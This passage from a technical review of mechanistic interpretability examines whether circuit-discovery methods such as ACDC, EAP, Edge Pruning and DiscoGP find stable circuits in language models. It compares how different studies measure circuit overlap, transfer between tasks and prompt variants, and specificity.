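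The other reason comes from splitting IOI by the order of the names. When the indirect object comes first in every sentence, or the subject does, the search finds sparse sheaves that work well without any of the three edges. But the split makes the task easier, because if the indirect object always comes first, a sheaf can choose the first name without detecting which name occurs twice. So other edges can solve each half of the task, perhaps by a shortcut. For the original mixture, Chen and colleagues found no good sheaf that avoids all three edges.

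### The same test on other search methods

To check whether the variety came from DiscoGP alone, Chen and colleagues also repeated ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on IOI. For ACDC, they changed only the order in which it tests the heads within a layer. That order is arbitrary because the heads run in parallel. For Edge Pruning, they changed the random seed and compared the KL loss with a task loss, which only requires the circuit to favor the right name.

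The last column gives the edges found in every circuit as a share of the average circuit. The number of runs may differ between methods.

| Search | Baseline | Measure or loss | Average edges | Accuracy | Edges in every circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Corrupted prompt | KL | 353 | 90.75% | 174 | 49% |
| ACDC | Zero | KL | 2,195 | 87.50% | 302 | 14% |
| Edge Pruning | Corrupted prompt | KL | 499 | 96.95% | 226 | 45% |
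| Edge Pruning | Corrupted prompt | Task | 320 | 98.65% | 35 | 11% |
| DiscoGP | Zero | Task | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 2% |
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | Zero | Task | 929 | 99.59% | 11 | 1% |

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a single circuit. But the table also shows that with corrupted prompts and the KL divergence, about half of a typical circuit appears in every search. Changing only the baseline sharply reduces this share for ACDC, and changing only the loss does the same for Edge Pruning. The lowest overlap between any two Edge Pruning circuits fell from 0.340 with the KL loss to 0.064 with the task loss. By comparison, the overlap penalty makes little difference to the edges that all 20 DiscoGP sheaves share.

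EAP has no random element, so Chen and colleagues varied only the names in the prompts. The resulting circuits overlapped less as the researchers kept more edges. They argue that the names are irrelevant to the task and should not affect the circuit. This result is weaker evidence than the rest, because EAP's circuits performed poorly on IOI. A method with noisy scores would return different circuits even if the model had only one.

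### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose four edges raise the logit difference by 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first and last together have the same effect as the middle two, so two circuits with no edge in common produce the same output. With thousands of edges, such coincidences should be common.

For the proof, let s_e be a list of D numbers that measure how much edge e changes each logit on each prompt, and assume that the effects of different edges add up.

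1. From E edges one can choose (E choose k) different circuits of k edges. Each changes the output by the sum of its s_e.
2. If no edge changes any number by more than B, every sum lies between −kB and kB in each of the D dimensions. Cutting this range into cells of width δ gives at most (⌈2kB/δ⌉ + 1)^D cells.
3. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall in the same cell, and their outputs differ by at most δ.
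4. If there are enough circuits per cell, at least two in the same cell must have a low overlap.
5. If both outputs are close enough to the full model's, compared with the margin between its first and second choices, both circuits give the same answers as the model.

The last step does not follow from the others, because two circuits can agree by failing in the same way. The proof rules this out by assuming that the pruned outputs stay close to the full model's, which is much of what a circuit search has to achieve.

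Additivity is also a strong assumption. The proof leaves out layer normalisation and treats the rest of the model as locally linear, although reducing the model to a sheaf with 3 per cent of its edges is a large change. An OR isn't additive, so the proof does not cover the simplest known source of alternative circuits.

The counting argument works only for a small set of prompts. The proof gives each head and MLP one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The bound allows at least 2^D cells, so the guarantee can apply only if D is below 156. With two logits per prompt, this means at most 77 prompts. The finer graph used in the experiments has many more circuits, but the limit on the number of prompts remains. The argument makes multiple circuits plausible but doesn't show that they should exist for a task as broad as IOI.

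### Different circuits, same behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked what differences between circuits mean. They kept the structure of their copying task fixed and changed only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. To corrupt the prompts, they replaced the repeated tokens with random ones of similar frequency.

They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with four frequency bands and a mixture of all four, drawing three sets of prompts for each. This gave 75 circuits. Removing a circuit from its model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than 0.5% in the other six.

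The circuits looked specialised, since those from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and the circuits for rarer tokens were larger in four of the five models. But repeating the search within one band also produced very different circuits. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Each circuit still worked about as well on another draw from its band as on the draw used to find it.

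To test for specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges shared by all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the same band. Adding random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

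For this test, Bayat Makou and colleagues define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but in every model the gain from adding edges equals the whole difference between the shared edges and the full circuit. The test therefore probably added all of the band's edges outside the shared set. If so, the result shows that a whole circuit found with one band works nearly as well on the others. This is still evidence against specialisation, but it reveals little about the edges found in only one condition.

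Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits found with common tokens were right on 71.7 per cent of prompts with rare tokens, while circuits found with rare tokens were right on 92.1 per cent of prompts with common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare tokens being larger. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, those circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the difference went the other way. Transfer on that task was still 94 to 99 per cent.

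A method that never detects specialisation would also produce these results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a test case with two real mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt: copy from the prompt, or ignore it and use a memorised table. Before searching for circuits, they checked that removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged only the copying and that removing the MLPs in those layers damaged only the memorised answers. Six of the ten models had learned both rules and passed this check.

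| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Transfer | 0.999 of the original accuracy | −0.06 of the original gain |

The same procedure clearly separated the two mechanisms in all six models. This makes the negative result on token frequency more credible, although two rules in a purpose-built model are probably easier to tell apart than competing mechanisms in a pretrained one.

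### A common core, or almost none

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Chen and colleagues found 11 shared edges, but they define a core differently, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Suppose a task needs one input from each of many two-input OR gates, and each search keeps one of the two at random. Across five circuits, exactly one input of each gate appears at least three times. The majority core, made up of the edges found in most of the circuits, therefore keeps one input of each gate and works perfectly. The strict core keeps only the edges found in every circuit. On average, only one gate in 16 has an input that appears in all five circuits, and about one in 524,000 has an input that appears in all of 20. As more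 circuits are added, the strict core soon contains only the edges that have no substitute.

So a majority core can recover everything even when the model has two interchangeable routes at every step. The stricter core of Bayat Makou and colleagues, which keeps only edges found in all five conditions, recovered 71 per cent of circuit accuracy in the smallest model and only 14 per cent in the largest, as this example suggests it might.

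The search settings account for much of the remaining difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC with corrupted prompts and the KL divergence. In Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small, about 51 per cent of a circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions. When Chen and colleagues used the same method, baseline and measure on IOI, the share was 49 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because the studies differ in their tasks, number of runs and level of detail in the graphs. But it suggests that the two groups would largely agree if they ran the same search.

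The low figures come from searches that replace removed activations with zeros, reward only the right choice between two answers, and in some runs avoid circuits already found. Zeros are also a harsher test for the Pythia circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used zeros on the copying task, the circuits in models with 410 million parameters or more fell to near-chance performance. These circuits depend on values from the corrupted prompt and are not sheaves.

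### What the model can do and what it does

A common objection to results like these is that an optimiser may find a subnetwork that can do the task but isn't the one the model uses. Cao and colleagues had already extracted some ability from a BERT with random weights. The three-edge sheaf may be a clearer case. If the explanation above is right, it solves IOI by giving every token equal attention and subtracting the names, while the full model directs its attention to one of the names. Finding many sheaves would then show that GPT-2 contains the parts for many solutions, but not that it uses them all.

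One response is to require a circuit to match the model's whole output distribution. A circuit that only has to prefer "Mary" to "John" can take shortcuts that this requirement rules out. Edge Pruning circuits agree more under the KL loss, which fits this view. Chen and colleagues instead think the KL loss makes the circuits look more stable than they are, because it forces the search to keep edges that preserve the general output but have little to do with the task. Both effects may be present. Matching the output is not enough to single out one circuit, since all 85 XOR circuits matched their network's answers perfectly.

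Completeness tests address the objection more directly. Sheaves A and B both pass, but this does not show that the model normally relies on the edges that only A contains. The model without A still has 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet it scores only 46.2 per cent, even though B can do the task perfectly by itself. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both sheaves, or the model's other edges interfere with what is left of B.

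Interventions during a normal run are more convincing. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the copied values at least 94 per cent of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band made almost no difference. This test doesn't depend on any discovered circuit. However, it worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so it is better evidence that the models represent the answer in the same format across bands than that they compute it in the same way.

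Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute over whether some interventions activate "dormant pathways" that the model does not normally use. Defenders of the disputed method replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. By that standard, a task can have several good explanations. Researchers who want to find the one the model uses need stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every part of the network and give causal evidence for leaving any part out.

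Chen and colleagues claim that their alternative sheaves are already active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. But most of their evidence comes from models with about 97 per cent of the edges set to zero, which is far from normal operation. Bayat Makou and colleagues are more cautious about their own circuits. They think their results show that searches are unstable and that several small circuits can do the same job, but not that the model runs several independent routes. They say that showing this would require ablating multiple circuits. For sheaves A and B, one could remove the 1,062 edges found only in A from the intact model, then the 1,193 found only in B, and then both sets together. If the behaviour survived the first two removals but not the third, either set would be enough to sustain it, as with the inputs of an OR gate.

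## Whether a circuit holds for other prompts and tasks

Good performance on one set of prompts does not show whether a circuit works on new prompts for the same task, whether it is specific to that task or made of parts the model needs for any task, or whether researchers can apply the method to another task without redesigning it. The answers can differ. For example, the full model, counted as its own circuit, works on every IOI prompt but is not specific to IOI.

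### The prompts on which circuits do worst

Most tests report a circuit's average performance, but *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which three circuits found by hand differ most from the full model. For each task, it paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's and the full model's outputs for all one million pairs.

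| KL divergence | IOI | Greater-Than | Python documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 2.09 | 3.91 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 4.23 | 8.03 |
| Largest | 14.64 | 5.31 | 12.07 |

The researchers emphasise the gap between the average and the worst cases, but the IOI average is already poor, far above the 0.69 that choosing randomly between the two names would give. One likely reason is that this test is harder than the original. The usual corrupted IOI prompt changes only the names, whereas here it could also mention a different place and object, so the circuit has to work without information that earlier tests kept.

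Some of the failures follow a pattern. Many of the worst IOI pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit. The dataset has only eight objects, so other objects could cause worse failures. On the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" even though the clean prompt did not contain it. This is spoofing, so the failure may be due as much to the corrupted prompt as to the circuit.

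The Greater-Than circuit held up best. In its ten worst cases, its top answer still matched the model's. Those cases combine a late start year with the corrupted year "01", which raises the score for a simple reason. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over the valid years, and the circuit gives the output for "01", which allows 98 years:

- Start year 94, with 5 valid years: KL = ln(98/5) = 2.98
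- Start year 41, with 58 valid years: KL = ln(98/58) = 0.52

The circuit makes the same mistake both times, but the late year makes it look much worse.

No sample can guarantee that it contains the worst prompt, but it can limit how common bad prompts are. To bound the 95th percentile, one can sort n independent results and take the one at position k = ⌈0.96n⌉. This value is too low only if at least k results fall below the true percentile. The number that fall below it follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.95, so

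P(bound holds) = F_binomial(k − 1; n, 0.95)

With 1,282 samples, this probability is 95 per cent. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9 per cent confidence, requires 31,236 samples. Neither sample size would reliably catch a failure that occurs once in a million prompts.

Another way to find hard prompts is to write ones on which the algorithm attributed to the circuit should fail. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds sentences to IOI prompts so that Mary is mentioned again. If Mary occurs three times and John twice, a circuit that suppresses the most frequent name should answer "John". If both occur twice, the algorithm gives no clear answer. GPT-2 small was right on 68.4 per cent of prompts where both occur twice in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026). That is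 well below its usual 99 per cent, as the algorithm predicts, but the model must be using something besides the number of mentions.

### Variation between samples

Circuits can also change when researchers draw another ordinary set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured how much a single edge's effect varies. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately on each prompt, without approximation. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates of the same effects often exceeded their mean.

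Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but edges close to the cut-off can still enter or leave the circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested how often this happens by repeating the search on altered datasets, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Average edge overlap | Average circuit error |
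|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generate new prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The researchers conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. This is doubtful because a new dataset of the same size should vary about as much as a resampled one, so something else in the set-up probably explains the difference. The averages for paraphrasing also exclude subject–verb agreement, which they did not paraphrase.

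Changing the settings had even larger effects. One comparison, on Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, changed both the baseline and the way EAP-IG combines scores across prompts. The two resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only about three, yet their errors were almost identical, at 0.19 and 0.20. The IOI results for this model are less informative about how much good circuits differ, because the IOI circuits, which had 3 to 12 edges, disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

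Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, but none of the averages in the table reaches it.

Part of this instability comes from the estimates and not from the model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how EAP-IG weights its gradients. Write a_k for an edge's value at step k on the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and g_k for the slope of the output there:

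- EAP-IG = (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ g_k
- CEAP, their version = Σ g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Suppose a value changes from 0 to 1 entirely in the first of five steps. The slope is 2 during that step and 0 afterwards. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 0.4, because it averages the slopes from all five steps, including the four in which the value did not change. CEAP gives 2, the edge's actual contribution. When Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from one template, the circuits CEAP found across the sets overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

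### Prompt families within one task

Some differences between circuits come from the model itself, and a better estimate cannot remove them. Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. IOI and Greater-Than circuits also depended on the template, as did circuits in Pythia-160M. Because nobody can list every possible wording of a task, the researchers doubt that anyone can find a circuit for the whole task.

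Méloux and colleagues got results on paraphrasing that look more encouraging, but they compared circuits for whole datasets, where averaging hides differences between prompts, and they did not paraphrase the task with the clearest split.

Franco and colleagues found similar families of circuits within IOI by tracing each prompt separately with ACC++. In GPT-2, the circuits cluster by the order of the names, while in Pythia they cluster by smaller changes in wording. Attention heads receive different signals in different clusters, so the models seem to identify the right name in different ways. Across four languages, the same components recurred in IOI, but the signals were often specific to one language. Related languages had more similar circuits.

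Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits transfer between versions of a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the type of word. For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer from variant i to variant j if it was less faithful on j than j's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain.

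| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry counts pairs of variants, added up over GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The overall transfer rate therefore mostly reflects that task. One-way transfer can mean that one mechanism contains the other. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three.

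Some changes to the prompt or task matter much less than others. Sequence completion circuits always transferred, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits transferred well between common and rare tokens.

### Whether the parts belong to the task

A circuit may transfer well simply because it consists of parts the model needs for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they selected the top 10 per cent of nodes. The nodes selected for at least half the prompts formed the task's circuit. They set the circuit's nodes to zero and measured accuracy on 200 separate prompts.

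The researchers summarise the results with two numbers. Reuse is the share of one prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task when the researchers remove its own circuit, minus the average drop when they remove the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Nodes and search method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
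| Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent across prompts for the same task, but removing the circuit for an unrelated task harms performance almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few neurons recur from one prompt to the next. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested only in Gemma-2 2B, behaved much like neurons.

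Much of this is due to the MLPs. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG's circuits consisted of 93.5 and 98.5 per cent MLPs, and removing that many whole MLPs would hurt performance on almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. The use of zeros does not explain the result, because the gaps for heads and MLPs were only slightly larger when Li and Subramani used means over corrupted prompts instead.

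The circuits depended more on the search method than on the task. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, but the circuits EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

Edge circuits can be more specific. Rai and colleagues compared the top 5 per cent of edges for arithmetic and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B and then searched a dataset that mixed the two tasks equally.

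| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task. This is compatible with the results for whole components, because two tasks can use the same MLP but connect it differently. Li and Subramani also removed a circuit from the model, while Rai and colleagues ran the circuit with everything else ablated, so the two studies tested different things.

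The mixed circuit matches or beats both single-task circuits without being larger. Only 2 per cent of its edges appear in neither of those circuits, so it seems to combine two mechanisms rather than use a third that handles both tasks. High faithfulness therefore cannot show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

### Combining circuits of related tasks

If circuits are reusable modules, combining them might produce new abilities. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this on a small model trained to edit strings of symbols. They learned a mask over individual activations for each of ten operations, such as reversing or repeating a string. They ablated an activation by replacing it with its mean over prompts for the same operation. The table shows how often some of the circuits produced exactly the right string. "Echo" means copying the string and adding its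 last symbol again.

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Repeat and reverse combined | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The repeat circuit can copy, as expected, since repeating a string involves copying it. More surprisingly, the combined circuit can echo, although neither of its parts can. But it keeps about 28 per cent of the model's activations, nearly twice as many as the circuit found directly for echo. The full model can already echo, so some of the improvement may come from restoring more of the model.

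The combined circuit also almost loses the ability to reverse, possibly because of the baseline. Everything outside the circuit is replaced by its mean over repeat prompts, which all contain the instruction to repeat. The replacement values could therefore carry that instruction into the circuit and cause it to repeat the string even when the prompt contains the instruction to reverse it.

The same problem may affect tests of a circuit on another operation. On prompts where the task is to swap the first and last symbols, the copy circuit's faithfulness was 0.64 over the whole output but 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers. Mondorf and colleagues take this to mean that the circuit is still copying. But the copying could also come from the mean activations, which were computed on copy prompts.

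### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose finding several circuits in a dataset instead of assuming that it needs only one. Their method, DCD-Cluster, adds a grouping step before an ordinary search:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score.
3. Compress these lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt.
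4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using the k-means clustering algorithm.
5. Search for a circuit in each group.

The grouping separated the tasks perfectly in all three mixed datasets. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2, it produced four groups of IOI prompts and three of sequence prompts. Each group's circuit worked mainly on prompts from its own task, whereas circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both tasks.

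Within a single task the results were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, 87 to 100 per cent of the prompts ended up in a group dominated by one variant. Four of these pairs gave circuits that clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups showed the pattern for two of the seven. For all other pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random groups. Rai and colleagues set the number of groups themselves in these tests, because the algorithm's own estimate split the prompts too finely. The results support treating the groups only as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues do.

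The method still requires a corrupted version of every prompt, of the same length, and a person has to write the corruption rule for each task. For ordinary IOI sentences, the rule replaces the second "John" with a random name. For entity binding, it changes the box in the question, and for addition, it substitutes an unrelated sum. The rule sometimes also differs between variants of a task. For IOI with three people, it replaces two names instead of one, so part of the difference between that circuit and the ordinary IOI circuit may come from the change in corruption.

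The need for corrupted prompts comes from EAP-IG, not from grouping itself. ACC++ revealed clusters of IOI circuits without corrupted prompts, so grouping seems possible without them.

### What a new task requires

| Methods | Prompts | Replacement values | What the researcher measures or traces | Training for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG | A set from the task | Usually an aligned corrupted prompt for each | KL divergence (except for EAP) or a score based on right and wrong answers | None |
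| DCD-Cluster | A set that may mix several mechanisms | An aligned corrupted prompt for each | Difference between right and wrong answers | Clustering only |
| Edge Pruning, multi-granular node pruning | A set from the task | Usually an aligned corrupted prompt for each | Agreement with the full model | A mask |
| IBCircuit | A set from the task | Noise fitted to the prompts | Agreement with the full model | A mask |
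| Uniform gradient sampling with learned constants | A set from the task | Constants fitted to the prompts | Agreement with the full model | A mask and the constants |
| DiscoGP | A set from the task | Zeros | The model's choice among possible answers | Masks |
| Information flow routes, ACC++ | One prompt | None to supply | The prediction or answer to trace | None |
| Attribution graphs | One prompt | None to supply | The predicted tokens | None, once the model has a dictionary |

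The corrupted prompt usually needs the most redesign, although software can help. Methods that trace a single prompt avoid this work, but researchers using them must trace many prompts to learn what a task's prompts have in common.

A search agent trained to find circuits for some tasks can also find them for others. *MechRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on twelve tasks, then applied it unchanged to seven other behaviours. Eighty more rounds of training on each behaviour made every circuit smaller and more faithful.

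Methods that learn a mask can overfit, because the mask may contain more numbers than there are prompts. Published results show little harm from this. On IOI, Edge Pruning did almost as well with 200 prompts as with 100,000. Mondorf and colleagues trained their masks on 16,000 strings per operation and kept 4,000 for testing. For the six operations that edit a single string, the circuits' accuracy was within 8 percentage points of the full model's.

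Such tests use new names or strings but the same kinds of prompt. In one of the entity-binding variants that Rai and colleagues wrote for Qwen2.5-7B, every prompt lists eight objects and contains a question about the first. The circuit for this variant had a faithfulness of 0.93 on unseen prompts of the same kind, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.
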